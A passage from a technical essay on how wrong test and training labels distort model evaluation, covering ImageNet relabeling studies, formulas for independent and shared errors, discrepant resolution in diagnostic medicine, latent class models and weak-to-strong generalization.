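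Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used image models to propose other labels and had five people judge each set of proposals, allowing an image to have several correct labels. The original labels matched the new ones on 90.0 percent of images. Two of the best models matched the new labels on 90.5 percent, and a combination of three models matched them on 91.2 percent. These models had learned from ImageNet's training labels, which came from the same procedure as the original labels used to score them, yet they were slightly more accurate than those original labels when both were judged against the new ones.

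The best single model led by only about 250 images. The method also favored agreement with models, since people judged only the original label and the labels that models had proposed. Nobody rechecked the 25,111 images on which all the models agreed with the original label, so any errors the models shared with the original labels remained.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators mark the objects that stood out in every picture in ImageNet's validation set. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8 percent on pictures that showed none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one correct label. The 2021 audit by confident learning had put the error rate at 6 percent or more, a correct lower bound but only half the new estimate.

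Even this estimate is uncertain. Guo compared the 2020 and 2026 relabelings and found that they disagreed on whether the original label was right for 14 percent of the images, a larger share than the estimated error rate.

### Why the corrected labels helped some models more

Volkov and colleagues scored several kinds of models against the original and corrected labels, leaving out images with no valid class. The last column covers 2,763 images on which a single new label replaced a wrong one.

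| Model | How it learned the classes | Original labels | Corrected labels | Gain in points | Accuracy where the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General training on text and images | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | General training on text and images | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | General training on text and images | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.4 | 45.9% |
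| SigLIP2-g | Images paired with text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet labels of similar pictures | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.2 | 35.9% |
| EffNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.7 | 36.3% |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.1 | 35.6% |

The models that used ImageNet's labels were still the most accurate of these overall, apart from DINOv3. But they gained little from the corrections and scored about 10 points lower than the multimodal language models on images whose original label was wrong. This may be because the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the validation labels, and these models learned to repeat them.

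An earlier, partial reannotation makes it possible to measure the repetition. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov et al., 2026) reports how often each model was right under the old labels, under the new ones and under both. EVA-02 was right only under the new labels on 5.7 percent of images and only under the old ones on 5.8 percent, so its accuracy barely changed. For GPT-4o, the figures were 9.6 and 3.6 percent.

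A model can be right only under the old labels if it gives a label that the annotators rejected. About 9.5 percent of the images had a rejected label and at least one valid new one. EVA-02 therefore repeated the rejected label on about 61 percent of these images, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o. The difference in losses accounts for about 2 of the 6 points between the two models' overall changes. The other 4 points come from answers that newly counted as right, and these have several possible causes:

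- **More room to improve.** GPT-4o had more "wrong" answers to begin with, so more of them could turn out to be right. This can't be the full explanation, because SigLIP2-g and DINOv3 started at nearly the same accuracy, and SigLIP2-g gained about twice as much. The two models differ in other ways, but only DINOv3 took its answers from ImageNet's labels.
- **Learned habits that are not errors.** Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing among the correct labels at random would match the original label "desktop computer" 30 percent of the time. Two leading models matched it 71 percent of the time, so they had learned which object ImageNet tends to name. This skill loses its value once every correct label counts.
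- **Scoring rules.** Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as right on pictures with no valid class. That helped the models that had not matched the original label on those pictures. Volkov and colleagues left these pictures out and still found a large difference.
- **Hints from models.** Annotators could see model predictions, which may have influenced them. When Kisel and colleagues had annotators review the disputed images again with GPT-4o's answers among the anonymous suggestions, GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 34 to 55 percent. Some of that rise probably reflects real corrections. Before this second review, four of the five multimodal language models already scored 37 to 39 percent on images where one new label had replaced a wrong one, compared with 27 to 29 percent for the models that used ImageNet's labels.

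Learned errors therefore account for part of the difference, but the data don't show exactly how much. Land and Bikel found a possible parallel in language data. One reward model, trained on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, matched the gold label on 78 percent of the items they had detected as mislabeled, while similar models matched it on 38 percent. Land and Bikel could not tell whether test items had leaked into the model's training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

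In a test of unsupervised elicitation, this kind of learning would favor the model trained on human labels whenever its training and test labels share systematic errors, so a label-free method could look worse than it is. But a model trained without task labels can still make the same errors as the labels. GPT-4o repeated more than a third of the rejected ImageNet labels. The same look-alike objects may have misled it, it may have seen ImageNet's labels during pre-training, or some of the new labels may be wrong.

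## Calculating what wrong test labels do to the score

The effect of wrong test labels on a score depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the model makes the same mistakes. The calculations below are for tasks with two possible labels, such as "true" and "false", so a model that gets a mislabeled item wrong always matches the label. Let *a* be the model's real accuracy and *e* the share of test labels that are wrong.

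### Independent errors

Suppose first that the errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to be wrong on a mislabeled item than on any other. The model gets a point when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90 percent. A model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 percent. A model that guesses at random scores 50 percent however many labels are wrong.

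The formula can also be written as e + a(1 − 2e), so each extra point of real accuracy adds only 1 − 2e points to the score. With 10 percent of labels wrong, the 5-point gap between the two models above shrinks to 4 points. Independent errors make differences harder to detect, but they don't change which model is ahead. When they are rare, they shrink the gap only slightly. If 6 percent of TruthfulQA's test labels had independent errors, the 1.1-point gap between the ICM-trained and gold-trained models would correspond to a real gap of about 1.3 points.

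The ceiling under independent errors is 1 − e. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved a more general version for any number of classes, provided that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the item's true class and that the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Under these conditions, the highest expected score is 1 − e, which a perfect classifier achieves. They conclude that researchers can safely use noisy labels to choose between models. Luck can still push a score above the ceiling on a small test. By their calculation, a score on 1,000 items has at most a 1 percent chance of being more than 4.8 points above its expected value.

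A score well above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign. *TamilEOT* (2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting whether a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished talking. It estimates that 97.1 percent of its labels are right and notes that a model scoring much higher would have to be agreeing with labeling errors. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) sets a fixed rule that a score clearly above the ceiling never counts as superhuman performance. Such a score counts as evidence that the ceiling estimate is too low, that test labels have leaked, or that the score and the ceiling follow different procedures. The rule makes sense because a model that was always right would disagree with every wrong label, so it would score at the ceiling.

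### Shared errors

Independence fails when the same items mislead both the model and the people who labeled them. Let *s* be the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. The model loses a point wherever only the label is wrong, which is e − s of the items, and gains an undeserved point on the shared errors:

observed accuracy = a − (e − s) + s = a − e + 2s

If the errors are independent, s equals (1 − a)e and the result is the same as before. The table shows the formula's results for a test of 1,000 items with 100 wrong labels.

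| Model's real accuracy | Model's errors | Errors that fall on mislabeled items | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 95% | 50 | 5 (independent) | 86.0% |
| 92% | 80 | 0 | 82.0% |
| 92% | 80 | 8 (independent) | 83.6% |
| 92% | 80 | 80 | 98.0% |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 86.0% |

A model with 92 percent accuracy can score anywhere from 82 to 98 percent. It scores 98 percent, 8 points more than a perfect model, if all its errors fall on mislabeled items. In the last row, a model with 80 percent accuracy scores the same as one with 95 percent accuracy because its answers match 80 of the 100 wrong labels.

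By the same formula, observed accuracy minus real accuracy is 2s − e, so the score is too high only if the model repeats more than half of the wrong labels. Medical researchers have studied the same problem because they often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Phelps and Hutson (1995), in *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy using a "fuzzy gold standard"*, found in simulations that independent errors lower a test's estimated accuracy and that dependent errors can raise it too far. *Effect of dependent errors* cautions that when a test and its reference tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement rises, but the estimate may still not be too high. For yes/no labels, the halfway point explains both results, because an overlap below half offsets only part of the drop in the score that the wrong labels cause.

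When researchers compare two models on the same test, the term *e* cancels:

gap in scores = gap in real accuracy + 2(s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are how often each model repeats the wrong labels. If they are equal, the gap in scores is correct. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulations of medical tests. The estimated difference between two tests was badly biased only when one test's errors closely followed the reference test's errors and the other's did not.

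A comparison between human-trained and label-free models could easily meet that condition. Suppose 10 percent of the test labels are wrong, and a model trained on labels from the same source repeats 60 percent of them, while a label-free model repeats 40 percent. The human-trained model then gains 4 points on the label-free model without being any more accurate.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

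If the error rate is known, the formula for independent errors can be run backwards:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

With 10 percent of labels wrong, the formula converts a score of 86 percent into a real accuracy of 95 percent. That is correct for the second row of the table above but 15 points too high for the last row, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone. For the model that scored 98 percent, the formula gives a real accuracy of 110 percent, which is impossible, so something must be wrong with the assumptions.

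Medical versions of this correction use two error rates, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm have different consequences. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives an invented example with 200 people, half of them sick. The existing test finds 80 of the sick people and the new test finds 95, and neither raises false alarms. Measured against the existing test, the new test's specificity appears to be 84 percent, because the 19 sick people whom only the new test found are counted as false alarms. Its real specificity is 100 percent, so researchers might reject the new test because it finds cases the existing one misses.

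*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two published correction methods in simulations. When errors were independent, the method of Staquet and colleagues recovered the true values, but Brenner's did not. Staquet's method could still give values below 0 or above 1 if fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of people had the condition. Both methods failed when errors were dependent. On real data from a test for precancerous cells, Staquet's method raised the sensitivity estimate from 65 percent to 89 percent, while Brenner's lowered it to 50 percent.

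The error rate is usually an estimate, so reporting a range of corrected values is safer. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, repeated its correction 50,000 times with different plausible error rates for the radiologists who supplied the reference diagnoses. It discarded any combination that implied a negative number of patients and reported the share that remained. Repeating the correction shows how much the result depends on the error rate, but it doesn't help if the software and the radiologists miss the same strokes, because every repetition assumes that they don't.

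### What agreement alone can show

Without outside information, comparing a model with one set of labels cannot show which is more accurate. If they agree on 86 percent of the examples, the score is 86 percent whichever one is treated as correct. The disagreements on the other 14 percent could all be the model's mistakes, all label errors, or any mixture of the two.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the same warning to companies that develop medical tests. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains that poor agreement can mean either that the new test is worse than the existing one or that it is better, and that no statistical method can determine which. Good agreement doesn't show that the new test is accurate, since both tests may be wrong about the same people.

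Agreement between the model and the labels limits how far apart their error rates can be. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. If they disagree on 14 percent of items, their error rates differ by at most 14 percentage points.

This limit is useful when disagreements are rare. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a language model produced both the training labels and the test labels for a smaller model. A language model from another family then labeled the 1,065 test items independently and disagreed with the gold label on 37 of them, so the two sets of labels differ in accuracy by at most 3.5 points. The smaller model scored 86.9 percent against the gold labels, and counting an answer as right when it matched either labeler raised the score only to 88.0 percent. The paper concludes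 that label errors explain a small part of the model's mistakes. This is reasonable for errors that only one labeler makes, but the check cannot detect errors that both make.

### Adjudicating the disagreements

To find out which side is more accurate, someone has to establish the right answer on the items where the model and the label disagree. The other items don't need checking, because each one adds equally to the model's total and to the labels' total. With two options, exactly one side is right about each disagreement. If the model is right on W of them and the label on L, out of N items in the whole test, then

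model's accuracy − labels' accuracy = (W − L) / N

A model that disagrees with 140 labels on a 1,000-item test scores 86 percent. If adjudicators find that the model was right on 90 of those 140 items and the label was right on the other 50, the model is 4 percentage points more accurate than the labels. This difference is exact for these 1,000 items if the adjudication is correct, whether or not the errors are independent.

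With more than two options, both sides can be wrong in different ways, so adjudicators need to be able to answer "neither". The formula still holds in that case. Adjudicators also need a way to mark questions with more than one defensible answer, which don't count as wins for either side.

The same calculation can compare two models without using the test's gold labels. Adjudicators check only the items on which the models gave different answers. If the ICM-trained and gold-trained models differed on about 100 of the 1,000 TruthfulQA items, a careful check of those 100 would show which model was more accurate on the test and by how much. Wrong labels on the other 900 wouldn't affect the comparison.

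A lead on one test could still be luck. McNemar's test calculates how often a split at least as lopsided would occur if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. For a 90 to 50 split of 140 disagreements, the answer is about once in 1,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's lead is about 1.7 to 6.3 points, or wider if many items come from the same question.

The test excludes items on which both sides do equally well, so its strength depends on the number of disagreements. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example in which one method beats another on eight problems, loses on one and ties on eleven. The 35-point lead rests on only nine problems, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 4 percent of the time. Many disagreements can also cancel out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*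 (2026) compared two models on commonsense questions and found 241 that only one of them got right, split 121 to 120. For another pair of models in the same paper, two standard versions of McNemar's test gave probabilities of 4.9 and 5.4 percent, on opposite sides of the usual 5 percent cutoff. A result that close to the cutoff shouldn't decide whether a study reports a win.

### When adjudicators make mistakes

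Adjudicators can be wrong too. Suppose they are right with probability r on every disagreement, whichever side is correct. They credit the model with rW + (1 − r)L wins and the labels with rL + (1 − r)W. The difference is

recorded lead = (2r − 1)(W − L)

When r is 80 percent, a real lead of 4 points appears as 2.4 points on average. When r is 50 percent, the adjudicators do no better than chance, and the average recorded lead is zero. Their mistakes make a real lead look smaller but don't create a false one, except by chance. If r is known, dividing the recorded lead by 2r − 1 corrects for these mistakes.

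The greater danger is an adjudicator who tends to make the same mistakes as one side. The table shows the average result for 1,000 items and 140 disagreements. The model's wins come first in each split.

| True split | Adjudicator right when the model is right | Adjudicator right when the label is right | Recorded split | Model's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–50 | 100% | 100% | 90–50 | 4.0 points |
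| 90–50 | 80% | 80% | 82–58 | 2.4 points |
| 90–50 | 70% | 90% | 68–72 | −0.4 points |
| 70–70 | 90% | 70% | 84–56 | 2.8 points |

In the third row, the adjudicators share some of the original labelers' misconceptions, and the model's real lead turns into a small deficit. This could happen if researchers ask another group of crowd workers to settle disputes about crowd labels. In the last row, the adjudicators share some of the model's misconceptions, as another language model might. The two sides are equally accurate, but the model appears to lead by 2.8 points. McNemar's test wouldn't reveal the mistake, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 84 to 56 only about 2 percent of the time.

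Adjudicators shouldn't know which answer came from the model, so that they can't favor a side on purpose or out of habit. But hiding the source doesn't correct a shared misconception. To do that, adjudicators need better information than either side had, such as a worked calculation or the original document. Even careful checkers can make mistakes. In *TamilEOT*, one person listened to 197 clips to check the labels. All seven automatic labelers contradicted the listener on three clips, and the listener was wrong each time.

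### Why medicine warns against rechecking only the disagreements

Medical researchers call this kind of adjudication discrepant resolution, and statisticians have criticized it since the 1990s. They mainly object to how researchers in many studies used the third test's results. The researchers corrected the old results where the two tests had disagreed, then calculated the new test's accuracy as if both tests were right wherever they had agreed.

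In an invented example from the FDA guidance, a new test and an existing test each classify 220 people, and a reliable reference test shows who has the condition.

| New test | Existing test | People | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

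The tests disagree about nine people. The new test is right about eight of them and the existing test about one, so the new test leads by seven. Checking everyone gives the same lead, because the new test is right about 212 people in total and the existing test about 205.

The absolute figures are wrong if nobody checks the cases where the two tests agree. Both tests are wrong about the same seven people, six of whom have the condition. After discrepant resolution, the new test appears to be right about 219 people, or 99.5 percent, when it is really right about 96.4 percent. Its sensitivity appears to be 98 percent but is actually 86 percent. The revised figure can't be lower than the original, because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin toss in place of the third test would raise the figure.

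According to the guidance, a reliable third test can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not how much more often. This warning concerns relative performance and results for other groups of people, so it is consistent with the calculation above, which gives the new test's exact lead of 7 people in this group. On the disagreements, the existing test made eight times as many errors as the new test (eight against one), but over all 220 people it made less than twice as many (15 against eight).

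The same limits apply to the earlier example of 1,000 items. If every item on which the model and the label agreed is correct, the model's accuracy is 95 percent and the labels' accuracy is 91 percent. If 60 of the 860 agreements are shared errors, the figures fall to 89 and 85 percent. The model is 4 points better in both cases, but we can't tell from the disagreements whether it makes 50 errors or 110.

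The bias appears in real data from chlamydia tests. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, reanalyzed results from 324 people at clinics in China and Taiwan. The test under study had a sensitivity of 87.0 percent against laboratory culture. The test and culture disagreed about ten people, and discrepant resolution with a DNA-based test raised the sensitivity to 92.3 percent. But the DNA-based test agreed with culture on five of those people and with the test under study on the other five, so it gave no reason to think that the test under study was more accurate than culture.

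Alonzo and Pepe recommend a composite reference standard, which combines several other tests by a rule that ignores the result of the test under study. They counted people as infected if either the culture or the DNA-based test was positive. They therefore also ran the DNA-based test on the 294 people who had tested negative twice and found two more infections, which lowered sensitivity to 82.8 percent. If they had found nine, sensitivity would have been 66.7 percent. A few shared errors in a large group of agreements can greatly change the result.

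Checking a random sample of the agreements takes less work than checking all of them. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows how to combine such a sample with the disagreements. In its invented example of 3,000 specimens, the new test's sensitivity appeared to be 90 percent. Checking 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of new and existing test results corrected the estimate to 95.6 percent. Reaching the same precision without the existing test's results would have taken about 1,450 checks instead of 800.

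For the 1,000-item example, researchers could adjudicate all 140 disagreements and a random 200 of the 860 agreements. If 10 of the 200 were shared errors, they would expect about 43 among all 860. The model's accuracy would then be about 91 percent and the labels' about 87 percent. Sampling makes both figures uncertain by roughly 3 points either way but doesn't affect the 4-point lead.

Researchers should report the original score and the adjudicated results separately. For example, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which assesses a test for infected joints, reports the results of additional tests on the disagreements but does not use them to recalculate the panel's performance.

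### Estimating accuracy without trusted labels

Latent class models use only the answers of several fallible judges to estimate both the true answers, which are hidden ("latent"), and how accurate each judge is. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) traces the method to Dawid and Skene, who used it in 1979 to assess doctors from their judgments of the same cases. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then revises the answers by giving more weight to the more accurate doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A later version called GLAD, which Chew and colleagues describe, also estimates how difficult each item is.

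A simplified case shows how judges' answers can reveal their accuracy. Suppose that three judges err independently and that each is equally accurate on true and false claims. For any two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, which has many solutions. Adding a third judge gives three equations with three unknowns. Say that a model and the gold labels agree on 86 percent of items, the model and an outside expert on 77 percent, and the labels and the expert on 74 percent. The left-hand sides are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. For the model, (2a − 1)² equals 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, or 0.81, so its accuracy is 95 percent. The same calculation gives 90 percent for the labels and 80 percent for the expert. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer to any item, and it works even when the expert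 is the least accurate of the three.

There is also a mirror-image solution, in which the three accuracies are 5, 10 and 20 percent. Only the assumption that the judges do better than chance rules it out. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proved that if three judges err independently, the counts of their eight possible vote combinations leave only two solutions, one of them correct, even when each judge's accuracy may differ between true and false claims.

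In medicine, this method has raised the estimated accuracy of a test that researchers had rejected. Lim and colleagues analyzed 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Measured against laboratory culture, a blood test called ELISA had a specificity of only 73 percent. The latent class models estimated that culture missed more than a third of the infections, so many of ELISA's apparent false alarms were probably real cases. The models' estimate of ELISA's specificity was about 95 percent.

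The weak point is again the assumption that errors are independent. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain that severe infections are easier for every test to detect, so tests tend to succeed and fail on the same patients. Labels have the same problem when an item misleads most judges. In their simulations, models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased estimates. Allowing for dependence reduced precision only slightly, so they recommend doing it even when researchers are unsure whether dependence exists.

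That advice only helps if researchers know which tests share errors. In the simulated data, four tests were related and the fifth was independent, and the models that allowed for dependence correctly treated the fifth as independent. But Albert and Dodd found that a wrong assumption about dependence biases the estimates, and that it is usually hard to tell from real data which assumption is right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which latent class models with different assumptions all fit the data well but gave different error rates. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results from several models.

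In the three-judge example, shared errors can greatly exaggerate the first model's lead over the gold labels. Suppose the expert is replaced by a second language model that has the same 80 percent accuracy as the expert but repeats four-fifths of the first model's errors. The two models agree on 83 percent of items, whereas the first model and the expert agreed on 77 percent. The calculation then estimates accuracy at 99.7 percent for the first model and 86 percent for the gold labels, so a real lead of 5 points appears to be nearly 14. If the second model repeated all of the first model's errors, the first model's estimated accuracy would be 101 percent, which is impossible, so the mistake would be obvious.

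Corrada-Emmanuel uses such impossible results to reject groups of judges whose errors are too correlated. Scoring each judge against the majority vote can't expose these groups, because it always produces a plausible number. But the check detects only some of them, and he reports that even small correlations remain difficult to handle.

The choice of judges therefore matters more than the choice of formula. Lim and colleagues advise combining tests that detect a disease in different ways, such as one for the bacterium and one for antibodies. For a set of math claims, a program that does the calculation would be a better third judge than another language model, because wording that misleads the other judges is less likely to affect it.

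## Giving human training labels a fair comparison

On Alpaca, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned one model on ICM's labels and another on crowd labels. The ICM-trained model scored 68.0 percent and the human-trained model 65.5 percent, a difference of about 23 of the 933 test items. If the models gave different answers on a quarter of the items, chance would typically produce a gap of about 15 items, so luck could explain much of the lead. If the lead is real, it has several possible causes, each of which needs its own control.

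| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The crowd labels contain too many errors | Collect several labels per item and combine them |
| The crowd's errors follow patterns that the model learns | Train on labels with the same number of random errors |
| The training method fits the errors too closely | Train on the same labels with a noise-tolerant method |
| The human-trained model had too few labels | Train on all the human labels that exist |
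| Any examples would have helped, whatever their labels | Put random labels in the prompt |

### When errors average out

A k-nearest-neighbors classifier illustrates why some label errors do little damage. It labels a new item by a majority vote among the *k* most similar training items. Suppose all the neighbors have the same correct label, and each recorded label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The table shows how often the vote is wrong.

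| Chance that each training label is wrong | 1 neighbor | 5 neighbors | 25 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 98% |

In the first row, workers sometimes misclick, and more data nearly eliminates the effect of their errors. In the second, most workers add the 20 percent back when solving discount problems. More data then makes the classifier worse, because it learns the majority's mistake more reliably.

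Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, proved a general result for tasks with two classes. In the simplest case, true and false claims are equally likely to get a wrong label. The error rate may vary from item to item, so hard items can have more errors than easy ones, but it must stay below one half everywhere. Under these conditions, the best possible predictor of the noisy labels is also the best possible predictor of the true ones. For any other classifier,

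excess error on true labels ≤ excess error on noisy labels / (1 − 2ρ)

where "excess" means above the lowest achievable error rate and ρ is an upper limit, below one half, on the error rate for any item. If ρ is 30 percent, a classifier within 1 point of the best score on noisy labels is within 2.5 points of the best score on true ones.

When annotators err more in one direction than the other, keeping both error rates below one half does not guarantee that a model learns the right answer. Suppose 60 percent of a group of similar claims are true, and cautious annotators reject 30 percent of the true claims and accept 10 percent of the false ones. They then mark only 46 percent of the group "true" (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1), so a model that learns from their labels will answer "false" for claims that are more often true. The difference between the two error rates is enough to reverse the majority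 label when true and false claims are this close to balanced.

The effect of label errors also depends on the learning method. Cannings and colleagues simulated data in which one class made up 90 percent of the items, then flipped 30 percent of the training labels at random. Nearest neighbors performed well as the data grew, and so did support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a wide margin between the classes. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, stayed above the best achievable error rate of 7 percent. One reason is that the flips raise the apparent share of the rarer class from 10 to 34 percent, and this method uses that share in its predictions.

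Large neural networks can also memorize individual wrong labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveys 62 training methods meant to prevent this. Some select examples that are probably labeled correctly and train only on those. Others change the loss, the penalty that training reduces, so that a single wrong label has less influence.

Another approach adds a final layer that models the annotators' errors. If annotators mark 30 percent of true claims "false", then when the model gives a claim a 100 percent chance of being true, the layer predicts a 70 percent chance that the annotator labeled it "true". The model can then fit the noisy labels without changing its own answer, and researchers remove the layer after training. This approach requires a good estimate of the error rates.

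Most of the surveyed methods assume that label errors don't depend on an item's content, but human errors often do. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), which compares training methods for text classification, found artificial errors harder to handle when they depended on content.

### Equally accurate labels can teach different things

In the control described earlier, Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked better in prompts than labels with the same number of random errors. So the tasks are not so insensitive to label errors that any labels of that accuracy would have worked as well. The control doesn't explain why crowd labels did worse, because the crowd's errors are not random.

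*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) showed how much the type of label error matters. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. In one test, the training labels came from a classifier that used only some of the features available to the student (the classifier being trained), so the student could easily imitate its errors. The student was hardly more accurate than those labels. When the researchers instead started with correct labels and flipped them at random until the labels had the same accuracy as before, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

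They then fine-tuned language models on several sets of equally inaccurate labels. The errors fell on random items in one set, and in others on the longest questions, the shortest ones, or the ones on which a well-trained model was least confident. The results varied widely. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, the models began copying the errors much sooner than they copied a weaker model's errors.

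Random errors are therefore a relatively harmless kind when there is enough data, yet ICM's labels still beat labels with random errors. One likely reason is that the control used prompts, which hold only about 160 examples for a task like Alpaca, too few to average out many errors. Another is that ICM's errors may be ones the model would make anyway.

Crowd labels as accurate as ICM's would probably do worse than the random control if their errors follow patterns that the model can learn. To find out whether the number or the pattern of errors explains the lower score of the model trained on crowd labels, researchers would first need better-informed judges to correct those labels. They could then add random errors to the corrected set until it was as inaccurate as the original. If a model trained on this set scored no better than the model trained on the original crowd labels, the number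 of errors would be enough to explain the lower score. If it scored higher, the pattern of the crowd's errors mattered.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the same point mathematically. In its example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but a student trained by one group has an error of 3 and a student trained by the other has an error of 6. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. If it can't, it filters them out.

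They also proved that no amount of unlabeled data can show which case applies, so researchers need some clean labels, though often not many. The proofs cover student models whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Still, they show that two equally accurate sets of labels may not be equally useful.

### Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

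A model that has learned a task during pre-training may need labels only to indicate which task it is. It can then become more accurate than the labels, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. They studied it as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on gold labels and had it label new items, then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on these labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on gold labels to estimate the best score it could reach.

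They summarize the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − small model's score) / (large model's score with gold labels − small model's score)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with gold labels. In one image experiment, an old classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy labeled ImageNet pictures to train a newer model. The newer model reached 64.2 percent accuracy with these labels and 74.9 percent with gold labels, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42 percent.

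The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but over 40 percent when student and supervisor were close in size. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

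Alpaca is also a preference task. If the same pattern holds for human supervisors, plain fine-tuning on Alpaca's crowd labels would produce a model about as accurate as those labels, even though the underlying model can do better.

The students must also have copied some of their supervisors' errors, because they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as the student began to fit the errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

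This might not hold for human labels. Burns and colleagues point out that a language model has read a great deal of human writing, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate than a small model's. They tested an extreme case of easy imitation by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 20 percent to nearly zero. A model that has learned common human misconceptions might similarly recognize them in crowd labels.

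### Training a model to disagree with its labels

Burns and colleagues reduced this copying with what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. It trains the student toward a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.2 and the student favors "true", which counts as 1. α starts at 0, so the target is at first the supervisor's 0.2. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. This raises the target to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student can keep its answer.

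With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, but it slightly hurt smaller students. It also uses some information about the task, because the researchers set the cutoff for "true" so that half of each batch fell on each side, which suits a balanced dataset.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later found a smaller gain from the confidence loss, which helped only slightly when tested with much smaller models, from the GPT-2 series, on preferences between more and less harmless replies. Another loss, reverse cross-entropy, consistently beat standard cross-entropy. Standard cross-entropy pulls the student toward the supervisor's exact probability, so a 50–50 label makes the student less certain. Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student toward whichever answer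 the supervisor favors, so a 50–50 label has no effect. It could also suit human labels if several people judged each item, since a split vote would give a probability.

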